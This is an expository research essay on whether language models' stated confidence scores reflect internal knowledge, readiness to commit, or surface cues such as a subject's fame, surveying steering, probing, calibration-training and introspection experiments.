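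A direction that moves the score may represent how difficult the question seems. The steering vectors in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* come from comparing 25 answers that Gemma rated "Almost certain" with 25 that it rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. But they were answers to different questions, and the "Almost certain" group probably had more famous people in it. The vector is then a mixture:

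v = v_knowledge + v_fame

If the score is roughly linear in the activations, with weights w, adding the vector changes the score by about α(w·v_knowledge + w·v_fame). This change can be large even if the score doesn't use knowledge at all (w·v_knowledge = 0).

Scorer A from the earlier example, which can only tell films from treaties, would pass these tests too. A vector computed from its high-scoring and low-scoring answers would point from treaties to films. Adding that vector to a treaty question's activation, or replacing the activation with one from a film question, would raise the score. Swapping activations between two film questions would leave the score unchanged. The control that swaps activations between questions with similar scores therefore can't rule out a forecast from public cues.

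Kumaran and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by including each question's success rate in the analysis, and they attributed about 71% of the steering effect to confidence. This deals with the possibility that easy questions respond more strongly to steering. It doesn't show what the vector represents, because a vector that made every question seem easier could produce the same figure.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a way to split a vector for verbalized confidence into the part it shares with a vector for log-probability confidence and the part it doesn't, and then steer with each part separately. The same method could remove a fame vector from a confidence vector, but it can only remove cues that the experimenter has thought of.

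Steering close to the output can also move a score regardless of what the score measures. Suppose a classifier computes its score as σ(w·h + b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Adding αw to the activation, with α positive, always increases w·h + b by α|w|², whatever the classifier has learned to detect. The effect of steering at the colon in layers 30–35 is therefore weak evidence about where the score comes from. The effect at the line break is more informative because the line break comes before the request for a score, but a cue such as the fame of the person named in the answer could be stored there as well.

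Good controls rule out some explanations of a steering result, but they don't establish what the direction represents. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) compares its steering vector with random vectors of the same length, which rules out the possibility that adding any vector of that length would change the score. Other work changes scores by acting on the components that produce them. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small circuit that inflates verbalized confidence, and *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) adjusts the score only when a probe indicates that a confident answer is wrong. Both methods aim to improve the scores without giving the model new knowledge. An intervention can evidently change a score by changing how the model expresses confidence, even if the model's estimate of its own knowledge stays the same.

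### What confidence training changes inside a model

Training on correctness labels might strengthen whatever mechanism already produces a prompted confidence score, or it might create a new one. Interventions on a model that hasn't had this training can't show which.

The closest evidence comes from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, which compares a model before and after calibration training. The training used the same reward as Damani and colleagues and cut ECE from 0.38 to 0.05. The researchers compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to each possible next token throughout a response. These probabilities differed mainly at the digit that expresses confidence and hardly changed in the reasoning, the answer or the surrounding format.

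They also compared the activations at that digit using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations arrange the same examples in the same pattern. CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer. When they converted intermediate activations into predicted digits, the original model ended up favouring high scores for both right and wrong answers, while the trained model shifted many wrong answers to low scores in its late layers. They conclude that training sharpens an existing confidence-related structure.

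For comparison, another version of the model was trained to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. The two kinds of training changed the model's parameters by similar amounts and in similar places, but the marker training made the late-layer activations diverge from the original model's. This suggests that learning to write a confidence score changes the model's representations less than learning to write the marker does.

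However, CKA describes the overall pattern of the activations, so a score could start to depend on a different feature without changing that pattern much. The existing structure could also represent how hard the question is. The researchers patched the activation at a single token, but they consider the results only suggestive because the intervention changes so little of the computation.

When a model writes more than one confidence score, a later score can also depend on an earlier one. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied research agents, models that look up documents over several rounds before they answer. The agents wrote one confidence score after the last search and another after the answer. To find out what the final score depends on, the researchers took cases with wrong answers and replaced an activation with its average from cases with right answers. This raised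 the final score by up to 0.36 digits when done at the earlier written score, compared with at most 0.07 at the last token of the answer.

The final score seems to follow an earlier score the model wrote more than it follows the answer it rates. The earlier score appears in the transcript, so the final score could partly copy something any reader can see. The effects are small, and the agents had not yet been trained for calibration. Xu and colleagues then trained both scores on correctness, which raised the average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.71. If the final score still copies the earlier one after training, calibrating the earlier score would improve both, and the improvement would not show whether the final score draws on the answer.

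No published study appears to have identified a direction for knowledge in a model, trained the model to score its claims, and then tested whether shifting activations along that direction changes the score.

### Finding the direction before training

Such a study would have to find a direction that represents knowing a fact and contains no cue from the question. To do that, it would have to compare two states of a model on the same question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the question the same and varies how the prompt frames confidence. This removes differences in the question's topic and the fame of its subject, but the resulting vector may represent an instruction to sound sure.

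It is better to contrast right and wrong answers that the model gives to the same question on different tries. The experimenter subtracts the activation after the wrong answer from the activation after the right one and averages the differences over many questions. As with comparing scores, this removes every cue in the question, but cues in the answers and the result of any answer checking remain.

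The crossover described earlier, in which one copy of a model learns invented facts A and another copy learns a similar set B, can remove those as well. The experimenter records each copy's average activation at the end of the questions, before any answer, and computes

v = ½ [(h₁(A) − h₂(A)) + (h₂(B) − h₁(B))]

where h₁(A) is the average for the copy that learned A on questions about A, and h₂(A) is the average for the other copy on the same questions. Within each pair of brackets the text is identical, so topic, wording and fame cancel, and averaging the two brackets removes any general difference between the copies. What remains is the average effect of having learned the facts, provided that each copy has also read about the other set without the answers.

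The experimenter then trains the original model, which has learned neither set, to give a P(IK) score on ordinary trivia. Finally, they add v to the trained model's activations at the end of new questions, in a middle layer, at about the strength of the natural difference between known and unknown facts. For comparison, they add a fame vector, computed from questions about famous and obscure people whose facts the model knows equally well. Invented results might look like this:

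| Vector added | Change in score before training | After training, if the score reports knowledge | After training, if it forecasts from fame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +0.02 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| Fame | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| Random, same length | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This test is informative because the direction is fixed before training, so it doesn't depend on the correctness labels or the trained score. If the experimenter looked for a direction after training by comparing high and low scores, they would find one whatever the score was based on, and steering with it would almost certainly move the score. If the direction fixed in advance moves the score much more after training than before, training must have made the score depend more on something that differs between a model that has learned a fact and one that hasn't.

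Adding the vector shouldn't give the model any missing facts, so its accuracy should stay the same while its score rises. If accuracy changes too, the vector is affecting recall, which may explain the change in score. The experimenter should also check whether the vector makes the model more positive about everything. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of injected emotional states, controls for this by having the steered model also judge a neutral passage that someone else wrote. In a confidence experiment, the model could rate an unrelated claim by another author. If that rating rises just as much, the vector isn't specific to what the model knows about the question.

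A score might respond to an added vector but make little use of that direction on ordinary questions. To test this, the experimenter can remove the direction from the trained model's activations:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. If the score's AUROC within topics then falls toward what the question alone can achieve, the score had been relying on this information. The size of the fall gives a rough estimate of how much.

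A null result could have two other explanations. First, training may have changed how the model represents knowledge, so that v no longer fits, although the CKA results suggest that the change would be small. The experimenter can check whether v still separates known from unknown facts in the trained model. Second, knowledge may not correspond to a single direction. In that case, it would be better to do the confidence training first, then teach the two copies their facts and swap whole activations between them. The experimenter would take the activation from the copy that knows a fact and insert it into the other copy at the same token of the same question. Unlike the swaps in Gemma, this one couldn't carry over a difference in topic or fame, because both copies read the same words.

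## Whether the score reports being right or standing by the answer

Suppose a model dates the Treaty of Kanagawa to 1858, four years too late, with 90% confidence. When given the choice to send this answer to a user or withhold it, the model always sends it. Its score may then accurately report an internal state, how ready the model is to stand by the answer, but that state is of little use to someone who wants the right date.

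Steering and swapping activations can't rule out that the score reports the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Those experiments show that a prompted score depends on something stored just after the answer, which could be either that readiness or an estimate of correctness. On the self-report reading, the score rises and falls with how well the model knows the fact, but readiness to stand by an answer might be only loosely related to that knowledge.

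### Predicting the decision and predicting the truth

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran tested four models that had not been trained to score their own answers and that answered without written reasoning. In the first phase, each model answered a multiple-choice question, either from SimpleQA with four options or from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam set with ten. A separate prompt then showed the model its answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, either in ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. Nothing in this phase mentioned abstaining. In the second phase, a new prompt showed the model the same question and answer and asked it to either give the user that answer or abstain.

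Kumaran also computed log-probability confidence from the probability of the chosen option, rescaled on separate questions to match accuracy. Each of the three confidence measures then has two AUROCs on the same questions. One is for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the other is for telling answers the model commits to from answers it abstains on. The decision–truth gap is the difference:

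gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness)

For example, Gemma 4's class ratings on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention but only 0.53 for correctness. Its log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness.

| Questions and model | Class rating | Number | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA, Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
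| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The class ratings have a positive gap in all eight cases, from +0.05 to +0.26. The log-probability gap is within 0.06 of zero in six of the eight. Numeric ratings mostly follow the same pattern as class ratings, but Gemma 4 gave 100 to nearly every MMLU-Pro answer, so its numeric rating could predict almost nothing there.

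The abstention prompt warned the models that it was better to be safe than sorry. Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35% but did not change the pattern of gaps. Kumaran also tested four reasoning models on four benchmarks. The gap for class ratings was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. Log-probabilities are a weaker comparison for these models, because once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, it gives that answer a probability close to 1.

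The models' decisions about when to abstain were often poor. Every model abstained more on wrong answers than on right ones, but on SimpleQA, Gemma 4 abstained on 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. A score that predicts those decisions well gives a user very little help in finding the errors.

### How a truth signal could produce the same gap

A positive gap doesn't prove that a score contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. In an invented example, a model scores 50 answers at 0.8, of which 40 are right, and another 50 at 0.4, of which 20 are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated. If the model abstains whenever its score is below 0.5, the score predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.71. The gap of +0.29 is larger than any in the table, and it arises because the score fully determines whether the model abstains but only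 partly predicts whether an answer is right.

Kumaran recognizes this problem and tries to solve it by subtracting the truth signal. Log-probability confidence serves as the stand-in for that signal, because it was the best of the three measures at predicting correctness. A regression splits each verbalized score into two parts:

verbalized score = a + b × (log-probability confidence) + residual

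Kumaran argues that if the verbalized score is a truth signal plus noise, the residual is only noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the score also contains a separate readiness to commit, the residual should predict abstention but not correctness.

The results fit the second account. Removing what class ratings share with log-probability confidence left a residual with a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. The reverse subtraction left a residual of log-probability confidence that still predicted both, with medians of 0.63 for abstention and 0.69 for correctness.

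On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's class rating kept about 90% of its above-chance ability to predict abstention after the subtraction, while GPT-4o's kept 17%. Kumaran also controlled for whether each SimpleQA answer was right and for the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 attempts. Adding the difficulty control changed the share that the class ratings kept by less than two percentage points, so the leftover part of the score is not just a forecast based on the question's difficulty.

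### Shared mistakes

The prediction for the rival account is too strict, though. In that account, the model abstains when its verbalized score, including the noise, falls below a threshold. Suppose every answer has a 60% chance of being right, and noise randomly raises the score to 0.8 or lowers it to 0.4. If the model abstains below 0.5, it abstains exactly when the noise is negative. The residual then predicts abstention perfectly and doesn't predict correctness at all, even though the score doesn't reflect any readiness to commit. The analysis therefore rules out noise that affects only the written score, but not errors that affect both the score and the decision.

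Errors of this kind are likely because the confidence and abstention prompts are identical through the end of the model's answer, so the model's activations up to that point should be the same in both. If the model overestimates an answer there, perhaps because a name looks familiar, the error can both raise its score and make it less likely to abstain. Log-probability confidence comes from a different prompt, in which the model was still choosing its answer.

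In three of the eight cases, the residual's AUROC for correctness was clearly below chance, at 0.40 to 0.42. Kumaran takes this as strong evidence that the residual isn't extra information about correctness. That conclusion is probably right, but the reversal may come from the subtraction. If the verbalized score and the log-probability share a bias toward familiar options, using the log-probability to remove that bias also subtracts information about correctness that the verbalized score never had.

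The residual could therefore be a readiness to commit or a bad estimate of correctness that the model uses for both tasks. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence, and claims only that verbalized scores are organized more around behaviour than truth, which the data support. The score misleads users either way, but a developer would want to know whether to improve the existing estimate or connect the score to a different one.

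### The decision inside Gemma 4

Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's activations right after the answer, in a prompt that didn't mention abstaining. The best probe for the later decision whether to abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.66 for the correctness probe. All three confidence measures combined predicted the decision with an AUROC of only about 0.82, so the activations contained information about it that none of the scores fully captured. The decision probe reached 0.68 at the end of the question, before the options appeared, so most of the signal must depend on the options and the chosen answer.

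To test causation, Kumaran built one steering vector from the answers with the highest and lowest class ratings and another from those with the highest and lowest log-probability confidence. All of these answers were correct. In the layers where the decision was easiest to predict, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 to 0.48, so they overlapped. The next step removed the overlap:

v = v_rating − (v_rating · û)û

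where û is the log-probability vector scaled to length 1. Adding v to the activations at the end of the abstention prompt, in the low-confidence direction, made Gemma 4 abstain more. The opposite push had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma 4 abstained on only 15% of questions to begin with. The log-probability vector, with its overlap removed in the same way, also changed the abstention rate.

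Something other than log-probability confidence therefore separates high ratings from low ones and can change what Gemma 4 commits to, but this result doesn't identify it. Like the earlier steering vectors, v may include fame. The push also came right where the model writes its decision, so an effect there is weak evidence of what v represents. The causal result comes from only one model, because the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80 in Gemma 3 and Kumaran didn't try to separate them.

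### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* makes a related claim about three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, again without confidence training. Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a linear probe to predict the success rate from the activation at the end of a prompt that asked the model only to solve the problem. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances. On new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance and the stated-confidence probe up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was below 0.04 in every layer.

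That number is weak evidence that the two signals are separate, because activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. A better test is to remove one signal and check whether the other remains. Miao and Ungar removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, and a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they instead removed ten directions that predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The confidence these models state evidently depends mostly on something other than the signals that predict whether they will be right.

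To change the stated number, they built a steering vector by comparing activations within each question. They asked for a confidence rating under 11 versions of the prompt, ranging from a note telling the model to assume it was probably wrong to no note at all, and computed

v = average over questions of [mean(h | stated confidence > 75%) − mean(h | stated confidence < 25%)]

where h is the activation. Both means come from the same question, so its topic and difficulty cancel. Miao and Ungar say that the prompt's framing cancels as well, but the framing is exactly what they varied. What the model knows about the question does cancel, which means that v can raise or lower the stated number without representing any knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, it moved the average rating from 45% up to 86% or down to 18%, depending on its strength and sign. A vector built from mathematics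 problems also worked on trivia, though only weakly in Qwen.

The relation between accuracy and stated confidence also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed a direction for each by subtracting average activations, the cosine similarity between the two was +0.26 for a prompt that asked only for a rating and −0.63 for one that also asked for a solution. They call this reasoning contamination and suggest that working on the problem interferes with judging it. But written reasoning can't be the cause, because the second prompt asked for the rating first and they took the activations before the model had written anything.

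Their correction uses the accuracy probe to set a target for each question. They measure how far each steering strength moves the average rating, look up the strength that should produce the target, and apply it while the model writes its rating. The final score is the average of 50 such ratings.

| ECE on mathematics problems | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
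| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, but the corrected score is the probe's estimate written out by the model, so printing the probe's output would give a user the same information. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models know how likely they are to be right but fail to state it. However, the probe makes its estimate before any answer exists, and on mathematics problems it could be detecting how hard a problem looks.

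The separation also appears in how models word their answers. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a single direction governs how much a model hedges. Hedging correlated only moderately with semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning varies across a model's repeated answers to the same question. A mismatch between hedging and semantic uncertainty predicted false answers better than semantic uncertainty alone.

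### What correctness labels would do to a commitment signal

Training on correctness labels gives a model a reason to drop whatever part of its score is unrelated to truth. Suppose the score is t + d, where t is a calibrated estimate of correctness and d is a readiness to commit that averages zero and is independent of both t and the correctness label y. The expected Brier loss is

E[(t + d − y)²] = E[(t − y)²] + Var(d)

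If d has a standard deviation of 0.2, it adds 0.04 to the loss, and removing it would save that amount.

Training could reduce the loss in two ways. It could make the score depend on a state related to truth, perhaps the one that accuracy probes detect, which would bring the score closer to self-report. Or it could leave the score tied to the model's readiness to stand by its answer and add a correction based on surface cues, which would be label prediction on top of a commitment signal. For example, a model that is 90% ready to stand by its answers on both films and treaties, but gets only 30% of treaty questions right, could learn to subtract 60 points whenever a question is about a treaty. Training may also do neither. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that a calibration reward lowered ECE without improving AUROC.

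*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* offers some evidence that rerouting is possible. The researchers sampled answers from Qwen3-14B and replaced the confidence stated in each with either a probe's estimate for that answer or the model's success rate on the question. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited text. On unfamiliar datasets, training on the probe's estimates gave a lower calibration error (ECE of 0.113) than training on the success rates (0.227), although the success rates were the more accurate labels. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to report what its activations already encode, but can only memorize, question by question, what they don't.

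That explanation is plausible, and most of the advantage came from how the probe ranked the training answers rather than the values it gave them. But the probe's ranking could reflect public cues that the activations also encode. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished reasoning model instead of the base model, ECE was similar, at 0.135. They didn't measure which answers either model would stand by, so we can't tell from either run what happens to a commitment signal.

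*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also tested multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, all the confidence scores stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89, including those from the probe and the trained models. Readiness to commit and correctness differ most on these answers, and training on the probe's estimates didn't separate the two. It could hardly have done so, because the probe itself gave these answers 0.67.

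Training directly on correctness can have a larger effect. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, the share of wrong answers scored above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. But about three quarters of the answers were wrong, so lowering scores in general could explain much of the drop. Training mainly changed the confidence digit and hardly changed the overall pattern of activations, which fits rerouting and correction equally well.

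### Telling rerouting from correction

Running the two-phase test before and after confidence training would help, if answers are compared only within groups of questions that share the same cues. Across all questions, training that corrected the scores on treaty questions as a group would raise the AUROC for correctness and could shrink the decision–truth gap, even if readiness to commit still determined every difference in score among the treaty answers.

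| Test of the trained score | Rerouted to a truth-related state | Commitment plus a correction from cues |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness among questions with the same cues | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Decision–truth gap among those questions | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| Steering along a commitment direction found before training | Moves the score less than before | Still moves the score |
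| Firmly held wrong answers on new topics | Lower scores, if the state registers the error | High scores |

The commit-or-abstain decisions should come from a copy of the model without confidence training. Otherwise the training might change the decisions too, and the gap could shrink because the model had become more selective about which answers it stands by. That would be a good outcome, but the score would still report readiness to commit, which would now match correctness more closely. Comparing the two copies' abstentions would show whether this had happened.

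The closest existing evidence favours correction, at least on unfamiliar topics. Yax and colleagues' trained scores followed how consistently a model chose one option, with adjustments for consistent errors that worked only near the training topics. Their study didn't measure whether the model decided to stand by its answer, which is different from choosing it consistently. No published study appears to have run the two-phase test on a model before and after training on correctness labels. A developer could run the behavioural part using only the model's outputs, without access to its activations.

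## Whether reading out an internal state counts as introspection

Researchers could disagree about whether a model was introspecting even if its trained score fell whenever its knowledge of a fact weakened, including on new topics. On a weak view, the score is a genuine self-report because it depends causally on the right internal state. On a strong view, introspection also requires a separate process that monitors that state and can go wrong independently of it.

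### The case for the weak view

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, defend a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection. Under this definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and a causal process links that state to the description.

Comșa and Shanahan apply their definition of introspection to two of Google's older Gemini models. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and explain how it wrote it, its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model can't do. The account most plausibly imitates how human writers describe their work, so it doesn't meet the definition. They also asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model correctly inferred a low temperature from how consistent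 and focused its replies had been. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the temperature had shaped the text from which the model inferred it.

Song and colleagues reject the definition because anyone could have made that inference from the same text. The self-report reading of confidence scores is stricter on this point, since it requires the score to depend on something the text doesn't show.

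The best argument for the weak view is that people may not meet a higher standard either. Many philosophers and psychologists doubt that people observe their own minds directly, and think people partly infer their own mental states as they infer other people's. The students Koriat tested seem to have judged their memories from cues such as how easily a word came to mind. If that counts as introspection in people, we need a reason to demand more from a model.

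### The case for the strong view

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. The second is that the model must represent something about its own representations, for example that it produced an answer by guessing.

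Their main argument for the second condition is that a language model does everything by using its hidden states. When it classifies a film review as positive, it reads out a hidden state that represents sentiment, and nobody calls that introspection. Suppose confidence training produces the score

s = σ(w·h + b)

where the symbols mean the same as in the discussion of steering, and training has chosen w and b so that s falls when recall is weak. This score satisfies the weak definition. On the strong view, it is no more introspective than the sentiment classifier, which has the same form.

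Singh and colleagues compare what a simple readout lacks to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. If experiments can separate these two processes, Singh and colleagues take that as a sign of the second process, but they don't define it that way.

A process that can fail separately from recall does not necessarily monitor recall. For example, a model might predict that it will answer correctly because the person in question is famous, and this prediction fails when the person's details are missing from the model's memory. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites earlier work on a Claude model in which the mechanism for recognizing a known name appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Such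 a mechanism could produce a high confidence score for a familiar name even when retrieval had failed, because it monitors the name and not the retrieval.

The strong view also fits some scores better than others. An "80%" attached to a treaty date is a statement about the date, and a model could produce it by considering only the treaty. Some philosophers think people often learn what they believe this way, answering "Do I believe it was 1854?" by asking whether it was 1854. By that standard, answer checking would count as a way of gaining self-knowledge. P(IK), by contrast, is explicitly an estimate of what the model can do.

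*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as hidden reasoning about the model's own policy, meaning how the model tends to respond. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their policies without explicit training for it. Singh and colleagues would probably not accept this as sufficient for introspection. They point out that the models studied by Binder and colleagues could have predicted their own replies by simulating them. A model can get privileged access this way without representing an internal state.

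### Predicting labels taken from the model's own activations

Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first kind, researchers compute a label for each text from a model's activations, show the model some labeled texts, and test whether it can label new ones. Success seems to require access to the activations, because the labels were computed from them.

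In 2025, Ji-An and coworkers trained a probe to separate ethical from unethical actions in short descriptions such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They divided the probe's outputs into two groups and used the group as the label for a model to predict. But a model could predict that label just by judging the ethics of each sentence.

To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe's output was still a function of the activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to nearly what it would get by always choosing the more common label. Llama-3.1-70B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results.

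This shows that the original success didn't require introspection, but it is weaker evidence that the models can't introspect. A direction fitted to random labels probably represents little that the model uses. A model that can't report such a direction might still be able to report whether it has stored a fact.

Ji-An and coworkers had also created labels without a probe, by finding the direction along which the activations varied most and dividing the texts by their position on it. Singh and colleagues found that a linear probe could predict these labels at least as well as the models did, using activations from layer 0, which represent the individual tokens before the model has processed them in context.

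Singh and colleagues applied the same test to a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and coworkers, which is closer to confidence because it concerns the strength of a model's beliefs. In that study, the prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon and coworkers measured how strongly the activations favoured each answer, sorted the strengths into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues' probes received only the layer-0 representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The table gives accuracy on a test set where chance is 0.33.

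| Model and belief | Model's prediction | Better of two name-only probes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, remembered answer | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-70B, answer in the prompt | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-27B, remembered answer | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B, answer in the prompt | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on about 450 examples while the models were given 30. Still, the names alone contain enough information to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes detect how common a name is, the same cue that makes confidence scores hard to interpret. As with question-only baselines, this result shows only that the models could have relied on the names alone.

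### Noticing an injected concept

The second kind of experiment changes the activations directly, so the model can't infer the answer from the input. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, told Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. To inject the concept for a word, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that word, subtracted the average activation for other words, and added the resulting vector to the model's activations during the test.

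A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection and identified the concept. It also had to report the injection before writing the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

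To test whether injection just makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The model did not say yes more often. The vector might also make the model more likely to mention the concept, and the model might claim to detect an injection because that is the easiest way to mention it. In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it found no injection, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

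A further experiment is more relevant to confidence because it concerns how a model judges its own earlier output. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often. Injecting it after the reply had no such effect. The text was identical in both cases, so a model's judgment of its output can depend on its earlier activations as well as on the text. However, Lindsey asked whether the model had intended the word, which is different from asking whether an answer is correct.

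Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four parts. The model's description of its state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, and the state's influence must not pass through the model's own output. The fourth part is essentially the strong view's requirement that the model represent the state as its own before reporting it. Lindsey says the experiments don't show this directly. Detecting an injection requires a further step than outputting the injected word, but a narrow mechanism that reacts to unusual activations might be enough for detection.

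Lindsey also stresses that the models usually failed, that concept injection doesn't happen in ordinary use, and that the results may depend on the few prompts tested. When the prompt didn't explain injection and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept.

### Telling an injection from a prompt

In Lindsey's main test, the model's state was unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a detector of any unusual state would pass. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they changed only the prompt, using lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. They tested open models because they couldn't repeat the injections on Claude.

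When the models had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", several often reported an injection after a change to the prompt. These included Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the two that had most clearly reproduced Lindsey's result. Llama-3.1-8B reported an injection on 33% of trials with a changed prompt and 36% of trials with a real injection.

Singh and colleagues then offered "prompt manipulation" as a third choice. The table shows how Llama-3.1-70B responded with one version of the wording.

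| What the researchers did | Reported nothing | Reported injection | Reported prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

After a real injection, Llama-3.1-8B was almost as likely to name the prompt as the cause as to report the injection. It reported an injection on 30% of both kinds of trial. Qwen2.5-72B nearly always reported nothing, including on 91% of injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that models could have succeeded in the original test by detecting irregularities in general.

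The 70B model's responses did weakly distinguish injections from prompt manipulations, though the results varied widely between concepts. When it reported any interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after a prompt manipulation. It also reported no interference on more than half of the prompt manipulations, even though the prompt contained the instruction to be obsessed with a concept, so some of its errors may come from misunderstanding the task.

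In the main version of Singh and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-70B detected injections best at layer 2, near the input, while in Lindsey's test Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through the network. A vector added as early as layer 2 may affect the model much as a different prompt would, which would make an injection hard to distinguish from a change of prompt.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their three-way test doesn't settle the strong view either. A model could pass by learning what injections look like, without representing its own states. It could also fail despite having a genuine monitor if the monitor represented what a state contained but not where it came from.

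### Detecting errors in the model's own answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the strong view as it applies to confidence. It uses a distinction from neuroscience between first-order accounts, in which the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it, and second-order accounts, in which a partly independent process evaluates the answer and its result can conflict with the choice.

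They treat the log-probability of a language model's answer as the first-order signal. They argue that a purely first-order system can't detect its own errors, because it always chooses the answer with the strongest signal. The argument holds when there are only two options. But a model that gives "James Monroe" a probability of 0.4 and two other names 0.3 each would choose Monroe and could still conclude that this answer was probably wrong. Testing whether a model detects errors that log-probability doesn't predict would be more informative.

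Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked whether that answer was correct. They then asked for a second answer. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second.

The table shows how well different signals predicted Gemma's yes-or-no verdict. The probe used the activation at the line break after the answer, where the earlier steering and swapping experiments on Gemma had located a confidence signal.

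| Predictor of the verdict | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.83 (combined with log-probability) | 0.74 |
| Probe at the line break | 0.99 | 0.96 |
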